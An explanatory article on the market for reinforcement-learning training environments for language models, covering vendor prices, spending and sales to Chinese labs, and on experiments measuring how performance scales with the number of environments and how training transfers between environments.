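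Some environments go further and simulate a whole company. Turing, another vendor, invented a pillow manufacturer named Cirrus Sleep, according to the American radio station WOWO, which cites a report in The Atlantic. Its fictional employees have salaries and personal lives, and such simulated companies come with financial records, emails, performance reviews and office gossip. Another simulation concerns a wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living home and includes more than 100 invented documents, among them a death certificate. A model has to work out which documents matter, which it would not have to do if given a short prompt and one spreadsheet. Cirrus Sleep's employees burn out and rarely take time off, and The Atlantic raised the possibility that models could learn such norms.

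### Prices and quality control

Barber and Denain's interviews, from early 2026, are the best public source on prices. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases a very complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to a SemiAnalysis figure they cite. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. If each copy supports 300 tasks, the simple one adds about $67 to the cost of a task and the faithful one adds $1,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. These prices come from a small sample, and several of the people quoted sell environments.

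Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That is about what a vendor would earn by selling the same product to four or five customers.

Mercor's own results give a rough idea of what such a purchase can achieve. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reports that Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for training a Qwen3.5 model. Its success rate on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks then rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. At the interviewees' prices, the training tasks would cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million. Mercor clearly benefits from publishing good results, and the gain does not show how far the skills carried over to other work.

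The price of a task can matter less than whether it works. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training. Suppose, using invented defect rates, that half of $200 tasks and a tenth of $2,000 tasks are defective, and that the developer finds out only after training on them. Including computing, each usable $200 task then costs $2,600 / 0.5, or $5,200, and each usable $2,000 task costs $4,400 / 0.9, or about $4,900. A developer might therefore reasonably pay ten times as much for careful work.

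Careful work is hard to scale. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck" and said that experts are easier to find than to manage. A researcher worried that contractors would have language models write their tasks. Another thought that good tasks require knowing how people use the software. Katya's experience suggests that vendors do not always make careful work easy. 凤凰网 reports that nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and that the project stopped two days after she started.

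### The market up to December 2026

The most widely quoted spending figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report does not establish what Anthropic actually spent. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel described the company as an aggressive buyer that worked with more than a dozen vendors, probably to make them compete on price. They believed that OpenAI bought from fewer vendors but spent more on training data overall. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $2 million per hundred. Google already owns programs such as Docs and Sheets, so it has less need to pay for copies.

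A billion dollars a year is small compared with what these companies spend on computing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the reported plan for environments would equal about 2.5% of Anthropic's annual compute spending. The company could spend several times as much on environments if it thought builders could use the money well.

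Mercor is one of the largest vendors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of AI models. By June its revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion. Much of this money pays for experts to write and assess answers, so not all of it is spending on environments. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments.

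The specialists are much smaller. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026, nearly all of them young firms with fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. Investors are still funding them. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July, partly from people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs, and its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

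Developers also build environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", which saves the vendor's margin and keeps a laboratory's training priorities secret. Secrecy became more pressing in March 2026, when hackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter recounts in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the breach had exposed how laboratories develop their models.

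American vendors also sell to Chinese laboratories. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. It got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data services in general, as EconoTimes points out. Neither Forbes nor ChinaTalk gives a separate amount for environments.

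In November 2026, ChinaTalk named nine vendors with Chinese business, though its evidence varied and did not show that all nine had sold environments. Its most specific finding was that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but they give no measurement of how much the environments contributed.

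Dependence on Chinese customers seems to differ greatly between vendors. AfterQuery reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China, while Mercor got 2% of its revenue there in the second quarter, according to Forbes. When rivals attacked Mercor over these sales in December, its chief executive said that Chinese customers bring in less than 1% of revenue, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor still plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese developers, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The American advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy wants targeted restrictions on these sales, according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026).

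Selling a finished environment to another customer costs the vendor almost nothing, and ChinaTalk notes that vendors have a reason to sell quickly, before better models make the product worthless. Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies had already found out which ones work. Resale therefore spreads the cost of building and testing environments, which can help each developer afford more of them, but several developers may then train on the same environments and leave the same gaps in their models' abilities.

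### The cost of 6,000 years of practice

Mechanize estimates that a training run on the scale of pretraining would need about 6,000 years of task-time, or about 52.6 million hours. The cost can be calculated from prices, and it depends almost entirely on how long each task is.

| Length of each task | Number of tasks | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 630 million | $126 billion | $1.3 trillion |
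| 1 hour | 53 million | $10.5 billion | $105 billion |
| 8 hours | 6.6 million | $1.3 billion | $13 billion |

No developer could buy 630 million five-minute tasks from experts. Eight-hour tasks look affordable at the same prices per task, with even the higher total not far above what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter, but longer tasks probably cost more to make. If a second person solves each one to check that it is possible, at $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement Katya first answered, the check alone costs $360 per task, or $2.4 billion in all. At $20,000 each, the price of the most complex software tasks, the eight-hour tasks would cost about $131 billion, slightly more than the lowest total for the five-minute ones.

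The labour is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If they all worked 40 hours a week, it would take them about 44 weeks to do every task in the set once. Writing the tasks and their graders would take longer.

Developers would have to generate short tasks automatically. A $1 billion budget for 630 million tasks allows no more than about $1.60 each, which only programs and language models could plausibly achieve. People could still check a sample of 1%, which at five minutes per task would take about 526,000 hours and cost some $24 million at $45 an hour. Sampling suits generated tasks fairly well, because a fault in the generator tends to recur in much of its output. It would be less likely to catch a rare flaw in a grader, which a model might find only after thousands of attempts.

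However, cheaply generated tasks cover only some kinds of work. SWE-rebench's 21,336 tasks are all repairs to Python programs, and practice on generated invoices doesn't teach a model to negotiate a contract. A developer could generate tasks automatically where programs can check the work, and pay experts to create the rest. If experts supplied a tenth of the practice, or 600 years' worth, in eight-hour tasks, that share would cost between $130 million and $1.3 billion at the quoted prices. The main difficulty would then be finding enough people who can write sound graders for work that programs can't check.

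## What happens when the number of environments is raised

More environments are worth adding only if the later ones still improve the model. Several groups have tested this by training copies of one model on collections of different sizes, usually with the same amount of training. The larger or more varied collection usually produced the better model, though often by only a few points. Nearly all the models tested were small.

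### Adjustable difficulty in RLVE

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful of these experiments in *RLVE*. They wrote 400 environments by hand, all of them puzzles or calculations whose answers a program can check. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers, in another it has to solve a sudoku, and many come from programming competitions. The model has to work out each answer in text, without running code. The environment can run code and only has to check answers, which is often much easier than finding them. To set an integration problem, for example, it generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the result to integrate.

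Each environment generates an unlimited supply of problems, and their difficulty level *d* has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, the list contains roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers, or three at level 0, about eight at level 10 and about twenty at level 20. Training begins at level 0, and the software tracks the top level separately for each environment. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the current top level, the software checks its accuracy there and raises the top level by one if the model got at least 90% right. Problems come only from the top four levels, so the easiest ones drop out as the model improves.

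The model can still learn from most problems at the 90% threshold. It makes 16 attempts at each problem, and at a pass rate of 90% all 16 succeed only about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), so about 81% of these problems produce an update.

Zeng and colleagues first tested this system on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, using a single environment, either sorting or multiplication. When they fixed the difficulty at levels 0 and 1, the model eventually solved all the problems and stopped learning. When they spread the problems evenly over levels 0 to 100, few were suitably difficult. Adjustable difficulty worked better, both on new problems of the same kind and in held-out environments.

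Adjusting difficulty is especially useful in a large collection of environments. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the top difficulty level was still 0 in some and had reached 12 in others. A fixed range of 0 to 20 included all of these levels but gave worse results for all four models tested. An experiment that added environments without adjusting their difficulty would therefore probably understate how much they can help.

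### From 1 environment to 256

For the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues randomly set aside 50 environments for testing and generated 50 problems from each. From the rest, they drew four nested collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The first contained only multiplication. The second added division, sorting and a number game, and the third added a dozen more puzzles, several of them about finding paths or shapes.

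They trained four models separately on each collection, using the same setup every time. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had only been through pretraining. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters each and could already reason at length, one from imitating a stronger model's solutions and two from earlier reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, each model had trained on about 51,200 problems. With one environment, these were all multiplication problems, and with 256 environments, about 200 came from each.

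All four models did better on the held-out environments each time the collection grew. The amount of practice was equal, so the improvement came from variety. This is good evidence that generating more problems of a kind a developer already has is no substitute for adding new kinds. The multiplication environment, for example, could have supplied unlimited new problems, but they would not have replaced the other 255 environments.

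The number of environments rises from 1 to 4 to 16 to 256, so even if accuracy rises steadily from one size to the next, each additional environment contributes less. Suppose, hypothetically, that every quadrupling added 3 points of accuracy. The first three extra environments would add 1 point each, the next twelve 0.25 points each, and the last 240 only 0.025 points each. Gaining another 6 points would require a total of 4,096 environments. The case for building more depends on the actual accuracies, which Zeng and colleagues plot as curves without giving exact values. If accuracy is still rising at 256 environments, that is encouraging only if another sixteenfold increase is affordable.

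The low end of the curve also depends on which environments were chosen. Multiplication has little in common with puzzles about graphs or strings, and a different single environment might have helped more. Each larger collection contains the smaller ones, so an unusually useful environment added to the collection of 16 would also be in the collection of 256. Repeating the experiment with several random selections would show how much of the pattern comes from the number of environments and how much from the particular ones.

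### The run on 400 environments

Zeng and colleagues then trained a model on all 400 environments and tested it on ordinary benchmarks. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had already undergone more than 20,000 H100 hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic, science and instruction-following. By the end, that training was producing little further improvement. Another 1,100 hours on the 400 environments raised the model's average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 hours of the original training.

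The new environments produced about 22 times as much improvement per hour of chip time. So a model that has stopped improving on one large set of problems can still learn from different ones. However, the improvement of 3.37 points can't be attributed to the number of environments, 400, because the two runs also differed in the content of the problems and in whether the difficulty adjusted. A run with adjustable difficulty and only 16 environments would have helped separate these effects, but Zeng and colleagues tested models trained on the smaller collections only on their own held-out puzzles.

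In a second comparison with a better control, Zeng and colleagues started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning. They trained one copy on the 400 environments and another on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. The copy trained on the environments scored about 2 points higher on average. The two copies were about even on the AIME, even though DeepMath-103K consists entirely of mathematics. Making DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 hours of GPU time. Making the 400 environments took a great deal of expert labour, whose cost Zeng and colleagues don't report.

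### The same number of problems, spread over four environments

Developers often have to choose between more tasks of one kind and fewer tasks of each of several kinds. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* by training Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 programming problems written by a language model. In one version, every problem was to write a function from a description and some example inputs and outputs. The other version had 5,000 problems of that kind and 5,000 of each of three others: finding an input that makes a given function produce a given output, predicting a given function's output for a given input, and finding an input that makes a function fail a test.

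Spreading the problems over four environments instead of one clearly improved results on two mathematics benchmarks, which neither model had trained for. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the four-environment model was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The single-environment model had also improved on the easy problems at the expense of the medium ones, a tradeoff the four-environment model avoided.

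The mixed version had a quarter as much practice at writing functions but did only slightly worse on single attempts. Apparently, either most of the benefit of this practice came from the first few thousand problems, or the other three environments made up for what was missing. Similarly, when Sancaktar and colleagues trained on real programming-contest problems in an earlier experiment, results levelled off early, and going from 25,000 problems to 81,000 brought no proportional gain.

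It is less clear that variety itself produced the better mathematics scores. Working out by hand what a program will return is much like calculation, so the environment that teaches this might account for much of the gain. Training on each of the four environments alone would have settled the question.

### Thousands of generated environments

Zeng and colleagues wrote their environments by hand because the language models they tried could not reliably produce clear questions, valid problems and robust graders. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automated the work by starting from programming-contest problems with known solutions. For each problem, a language model writes a program that generates new inputs, and the known solutions supply the answers. The pipeline rejects a problem if its solutions disagree, since this means that the input generator is faulty or the problem has more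 than one right answer. The pipeline produced 2,739 environments from 4,973 contest problems.

Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were each trained on nested sets of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments, with a fixed training budget. They were then scored on their average across five existing benchmarks, three in mathematics and two covering broader knowledge and reasoning. Both models improved as the number of environments grew. With the full set, the 1.7B model's score rose from 25.7% before training to 40.2%, and the 4B model's from 35.9% to 54.3%.

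Much of that improvement came with only eight environments. In Xu and colleagues' graph, scores across the four sizes range from about 34% to 40% for the smaller model and from about 52% to 54% for the larger. Eight environments account for roughly 8 of the smaller model's 14 points of improvement and 16 of the larger model's 18. Some of this early gain probably comes from learning to reason at length and to present an answer properly, which a pretrained model can learn from almost any environment. Training on 7,500 ordinary mathematics problems raised the 4B model's score to 52.0%, about the same as training on the eight environments.

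The remaining 2,731 environments added about 2 points for the 4B model and 6 for the 1.7B model. A gain of two points on an average of five benchmarks can still be worthwhile, especially when a program builds the environments. Two model sizes are not enough to establish that larger models gain less from this kind of variety, but if they do, results from the 1.5B models that Zeng and colleagues mostly used would overstate the benefit for larger models.

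Xu and colleagues also point out that, with a fixed budget, more environments mean less practice in each, so the model reaches lower difficulty levels. Their software handles this by training on 64 environments at a time. It replaces an environment when the model stops reaching harder levels in it, and may bring it back later. The 4B model did worse when they removed either this rotation or the difficulty control.

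These experiments count environments differently, so their results cannot be combined into a single curve. SCALER treats each contest problem as its own environment, because a program can vary the problem's inputs. Sancaktar and colleagues count 20,000 different programming problems as one environment, because they all require the same kind of answer. Going from one environment to four in their experiment may therefore add more variety than going from 512 to 2,739 in SCALER.

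### Diminishing returns

The puzzles in RLVE and SCALER usually take a single written answer. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically built 85 environments in which a model uses software tools over many turns, such as a simulated shop or travel service with its own database. The environments have 842 tools in total. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on all 85 environments and on random subsets of 50 and 75. In each case the model first imitated successful examples and then went through reinforcement learning.

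Results on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use, improved with each increase for all three models. The gain from 50 to 75 environments was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign of diminishing returns. But the first step adds 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first gain would be two and a half times the second even if every environment contributed equally. Xu and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the number of tasks constant. If tasks increased in proportion to environments, 50 environments would supply about 1,500 of the full set's 2,575 tasks, and some of the improvement could come from having more tasks.

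They also compare their models with models from two other projects that used more environments. The scores are averages over four tool-use benchmarks.

| Training | Environments | Tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3's own | – | – | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| AgentWorldModel | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

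The project with the most environments did worst, and its 8B model ended up slightly below the model it started from. The projects differ in many other ways, so this does not mean that extra environments do harm. After imitation alone, EnvFactory's 4B model had reached 27.3, already higher than AgentWorldModel's. AgentWorldModel used reinforcement learning without an imitation stage, according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, an overview of such projects. The table does show that the number of environments is a poor guide to how good the resulting model will be.

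AgentWorldModel itself and a similar project called Agent-World may provide better evidence of flattening. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that gains in both projects were steep with the first environments and much smaller after that.

Returns should diminish even if skills transfer broadly, because later environments increasingly help with work that earlier ones already covered. A flattening curve can therefore indicate either success or a lack of variety, and the developer needs to know the score at which it flattens to tell which. If held-out accuracy levels off at 95%, the developer has enough environments, but if it levels off at 60%, the new environments are too much like the old ones and building more by the same method will not help. The score is only informative if the held-out test is broad enough.

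An older result from video games shows how much variety a model can need even within one environment. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games whose levels are generated by a program. They trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same game. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels and much worse on new ones, and in some games closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Zeng and colleagues see their own result as similar. However, a new Procgen level is more like a new sorting problem than a new environment, since the rules and the goal stay the same. Procgen therefore supports the point that variety prevents a model from memorising, but it doesn't show that practice at one game helps with another.

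### Depth against number

At the prices builders quoted in early 2026, $3 million would buy 150 simple copies of websites or ten faithful copies of a product as complex as Slack. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue for the faithful copies. They built simulated applications for training models to use a computer through its screen. They call an application deep if every procedure its tasks require works from start to finish and leaves a result in the database that a program can check. A booking site with many pages is still shallow if users can't set the number of guests.

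They built twelve such applications. Ten imitate whole products, such as an email service, a bank, a hospital billing system and a lodging rental site. The other two each present one control that models often fail to operate, either a date picker or a set of nested filters, in hundreds of designs. Training on all twelve raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score on 14 tests from 36.5% to 67.1%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 80.7%.

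The model achieved this by imitation. GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, a grader kept the 21,009 attempts that succeeded, and the smaller model learned to reproduce them. The result therefore shows how useful the applications are as a source of examples. Pandya and colleagues also used five of the applications for reinforcement learning, starting from the model that had learned by imitation. The model's score on 125 new tasks in those five applications rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, or about 12 more tasks. They did not repeat the reinforcement learning with a different number of applications.

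The test of depth compares two small training sets, both built for the same two live websites. One came from shallow applications with short, self-contained tasks, and the other came from deep applications in which early actions affect what the model can do later.

| Live website | Before training | After shallow training | After deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Hugging Face | 48% | 48% | 65% |

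Each website has only a few dozen tasks, so the drop on Allrecipes amounts to one or two tasks and could easily be chance. The rise on Hugging Face is more convincing because the model also got stuck less often, running out of actions on 9 of the 37 tasks, down from 15. But the two training sets were only roughly equal in size, and the deep one had longer tasks as well as better applications. Longer tasks might have produced some of the improvement even in equally simple applications.

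Pandya and colleagues also say that shallow environments below some threshold add only noise, but they did not test this by steadily increasing the number of shallow environments. A hundred shallow applications might still teach a model something that one or two do not.

Another of their experiments supports raising the number of environments. They increased the imitation data in two ways. When they took more examples from the same applications, going from about 6,400 to 20,000, results inside those applications kept improving. On two live-website benchmarks, though, the WebVoyager score barely moved, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. When they added applications instead, results inside the applications kept improving and the WebVoyager score was highest with the full set. This matches what Zeng and colleagues found with puzzles, although this experiment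 used imitation. Adding depth and adding environments therefore don't really conflict, except when they have to share a budget.

The two single-control applications give more mixed evidence for gap-filling. Training on date pickers alone raised the success rate on unfamiliar date pickers from 34.0% to 54.0%, as supporters of gap-filling would expect, but training on filters alone raised it to 50.7%. Most of the improvement evidently came from something the two exercises share, perhaps reading a control's current state and correcting it. Training on both gave 57.3%, while training on all twelve applications gave 52.0%, so the ten further applications did not help with this weakness and may have diluted the practice.

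Repairs to an application can also matter more than additions. In the lodging site, a faulty control for the number of guests had made many booking tasks impossible, so a model couldn't learn to complete them. Pandya and colleagues fixed this and other faults, regenerated the tasks, and trained a new model, which scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% for the old one. The models were tested on different versions of the site with different tasks, so some of the rise may reflect a fairer test.

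### Evidence from large models

The models in these comparisons have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Developers of much larger models have said that environments matter, but they have published less evidence that isolates the effect of the number of environments. Alibaba, for example, credits environments for most of Qwen3.5's gains, but it is comparing two generations of models that also differ in other ways.

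DeepSeek's report on V3.2 contains a more useful comparison. DeepSeek had language models generate more than 1,800 environments for tool use and trained a version of V3.2 by reinforcement learning on those tasks alone. That version improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use, while a version whose reinforcement learning covered only code and search did not. This supports the view that a model needs practice in roughly the right area, and at a larger scale than the small experiments can reach. But the two versions differed in the kind of environment they trained on, so the comparison doesn't show whether 200 generated environments would have done as well as 1,800.

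A large developer could afford to test the effect of raising the number of environments. Four runs the size of R1-Zero's, one for each collection, would take about 400,000 hours of chip time, or $800,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. That is less than a thousandth of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments. Developers that spend this much have probably run similar tests, and they have a commercial reason to keep the results private.

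### How closely the tests resemble the training

In RLVE, no held-out environment appears in training, but many closely resemble training environments. The 256 training environments include SkyscraperSumPuzzle, CountdownEqual, SingleStackSorting, StoneGame and SubsetSum, none of which is in the collection of 16. The held-out environments include SkyscraperPuzzle, CountdownClose, DoubleStackSorting, StoneIntervalsGame and SubsetSumSequence. A larger collection is more varied, but it is also more likely to contain something very similar to each test. Some of the improvement from 16 to 256 could come from these near matches, which would be closer to gap-filling than to broad transfer.

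Zeng and colleagues could check this without new training by scoring the held-out environments that have a close relative in training separately from those that have none. If both groups improve equally, the case for broad transfer becomes much stronger. Even then, the same people wrote all 400 environments, in the same format and with the same idea of what makes a good puzzle. A random test set from this collection is therefore a fair way to predict how a model will do on the next puzzle they write, but it gives little indication of how the model would handle a different kind of task, such as preparing a tax return.

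Outside benchmarks are written independently of the training environments, but the ones used here cover similar subjects. SCALER's environments are algorithm problems, and three of its five benchmarks are in mathematics. EnvFactory trains models to use tools and tests them on tool use.

Echoverse reports smaller gains on tasks further from its training environments. The model's average score rose by 30.6 points across 14 tests, only two of which use designs missing from the training. On live websites, the same model gained 5.0 points on WebVoyager and 2.9 on Online-Mind2Web, using a hosted browser that avoids most blocking of automated visitors. Pandya and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, because those benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public pages, while their applications mostly involve changing records behind a login.

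## How far training carries over to unfamiliar environments

Two months after OpenAI released o1, Aidan McLaughlin (2024) argued in *The Problem with Reasoners* that models trained on checkable problems "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training". He pointed out that an early version of o1 did worse than GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model, at personal writing and no better at editing. A smaller version, o1-mini, only matched the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on a test of emotional understanding. McLaughlin also asked an early R1 and an ordinary chat model for a haiku, and could not tell from the reasoning which model was which.

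A haiku is only one example, and comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. McLaughlin himself found o1 very good at unfamiliar tasks, which he attributed to its size. He also claimed that the training fails to help with other work and that it "seems to eat away at other competencies". These two claims need separate tests. If the second is right, each new environment could widen some gaps while closing another.

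A forum post, *the problem with reasoners by aidan mclaughin*, replied that the method doesn't need easily checked answers, because a model can improve as long as it is slightly better at judging answers than at guessing them. That would let developers train on more kinds of work, but it doesn't show that skills carry over from one kind to another.

### Degrees of transfer

How much carries over depends on how far the test departs from the training.

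| Degree | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks, same environment | Only the difficulty | An agent that practised easy purchases on a simulated shopping site gets difficult ones |
| New environment, same interface | The problem and its rules | A model that practised written puzzles gets an unfamiliar puzzle and still answers in text, as in RLVE |
| Changed interface or rules | Names of tools, effects of actions or order of steps | The shopping site's "search" command becomes "find" |
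| Different domain | The subject, and much of the knowledge it requires | A model that practised mathematics has to write an essay |

The table doesn't rank the changes by difficulty. An agent that handles a new subject well can still fail when a command is renamed, and real tasks often involve several of these changes at once.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it makes items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores by typing commands, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. The researchers divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the 7B model did before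 training, then trained separate copies on the easy and hard tasks.

| Environment | 7B score on hard tasks before training | After easy tasks only | After hard tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced most of the improvement that training on hard tasks did, from 64% of it in SearchQA to 94% in WebShop and BabyAI. One likely reason is that the untrained model failed many tasks because it didn't know how the environment worked. ALFWorld, for instance, returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command. A model that learns which commands are valid can use that knowledge on every chore. Training also reduced the number of turns the agents needed. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3B model needed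 about 4 turns per task, down from 11.

For a developer, this means that an environment can be useful even when the model almost never passes its hardest tasks.

### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues then tested each trained model in the four environments it had not practised in. These differ in subject, in the commands they accept and in how they describe a situation, so the test combines a changed interface with a new domain. The 7B model's scores were:

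| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | – |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 | +3.13 |
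| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

On average, training raised the 7B model's score by 41.5 points in the environment it practised in and by 3.4 points in unfamiliar ones. For the 3B model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points. Skills carried over, since 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose, but the gains there were small.

Training in one environment also made the 7B model more uneven, even as its average score rose. The standard deviation of its five scores was 15 points before training and between 21 and 27 afterwards. Scores in different environments are not strictly comparable, but the spread grew whichever of the five environments the model trained in.

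The largest gain in another environment came from training in SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score by 18 points. Both environments require skill at searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search box, while the trained one had learned to search for the key details. Training in WebShop, by contrast, raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

The largest loss was on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues found that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and that the agent came to depend on the list. But the 3B model, trained with the same list, improved on WebShop by 13 points, which makes the 7B model's loss harder to explain. The difference suggests that a developer cannot reliably predict from one model which environments will help another model.

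Training in a second environment gave better results. A model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly more than a model trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell by only 0.18 points. Filling gaps in capability requires models to keep earlier gains in this way, because a developer gains little from fixing one weakness if doing so undoes the previous fix.

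Small gains in unfamiliar environments may also add up. Training in WebShop alone raised the TextCraft score by about 7 points, and training in BabyAI alone raised it by about 6. Training in both, one after the other, raised it by nearly 16. However, the TextCraft score is easy to raise, since training in almost any environment seems to help. The ALFWorld score is much harder to raise by training in other environments, and it fell in all three sequences that began with TextCraft and continued elsewhere.

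The order of training also mattered. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than training on the same two environments in the reverse order.

### Training that makes other work worse

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), and tested it in the others. Of the 18 success rates they report for unfamiliar environments, 16 were lower than before training, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less.

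Training in one environment could lower performance in another even when the two were similar. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve finding and handling objects, yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld success rate from 18.0% to 10.0%. Training in Sokoban, which does not resemble SciWorld's laboratory setting, lowered it less, to 13.0%.

The starting models may explain part of the contrast with Xi and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues used one model briefly trained by reinforcement learning in WebShop and another that had imitated examples from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, so both had recently learned skills to lose. The first model's success rate in WebShop, for example, fell from 34.4% to 15.2% after it trained in ALFWorld. But this can't be the whole explanation, because its success rate in ALFWorld, where it had received no special training, fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after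 more training in WebShop. The two groups also used different families of models.

Liu and colleagues found that environments that gave the agent more to read and took more steps to solve tended to do less harm, though with only four environments other explanations remain possible. To limit the damage, they also added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions the agent read during training. The model trained in WebShop from the second starting point then scored 25.8% in ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% without the added details and slightly less than 25.8% before training. The other 14 success rates measured with added details remained below their levels before training.

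Reasoning in text before acting made a much larger difference. After training in ALFWorld, the second model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks with reasoning, but on 1.0% when Liu and colleagues trained and tested it without reasoning. Both versions did well in ALFWorld. A model can evidently learn shortcuts that work in the training environment but fail outside it, and testing in the same environment won't reveal them.

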